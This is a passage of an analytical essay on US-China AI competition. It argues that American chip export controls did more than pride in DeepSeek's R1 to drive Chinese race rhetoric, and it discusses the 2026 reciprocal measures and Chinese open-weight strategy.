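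If pride in DeepSeek had been the main cause, Chinese race talk should have peaked in early 2025 and faded as other companies overtook it. If American restrictions were the main cause, it should have grown whenever Washington added new ones. The comparison is rough because nobody seems to have counted such language over time, but the reciprocal measures came mostly in 2026, more than a year after the celebrations, and followed new American restrictions, Mythos and Kimi K3. Chinese analysts also watched the American side closely. In its account of the May summit, Cai's centre at Fudan University noted a bill in Congress to tighten controls on chipmaking tools and a report on American AI leadership that Anthropic published while the presidents were meeting.

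Most of the Chinese policies that look like racing are also older than R1. Since 2017, China has aimed to lead the world in AI, and the export controls of 2022 gave it a strong reason to make its own chips. An article in Lawfare argues that tighter controls now strengthen the system they are meant to weaken, because companies that can't get chips abroad depend more on the Chinese government and have more reason to adopt its priorities. DeepSeek's work with Huawei partly fits that description.

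DeepSeek's clearest direct influence was on how Chinese companies compete. Other start-ups saw from the attention it received that giving models away could attract investors and talented staff (Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*). Even here, the chip shortage was another motive, since a company that can't serve many users loses less by letting others run its model.

To the extent that DeepSeek fed a Chinese race story, it probably did so more by alarming Americans than by making Chinese people proud. Americans who were already worried about China took R1 as proof that the United States was losing its lead, and some used it to argue for tighter controls. Chinese officials and scholars responded to the restrictions that followed with much more anger and urgency than they had shown about American models.
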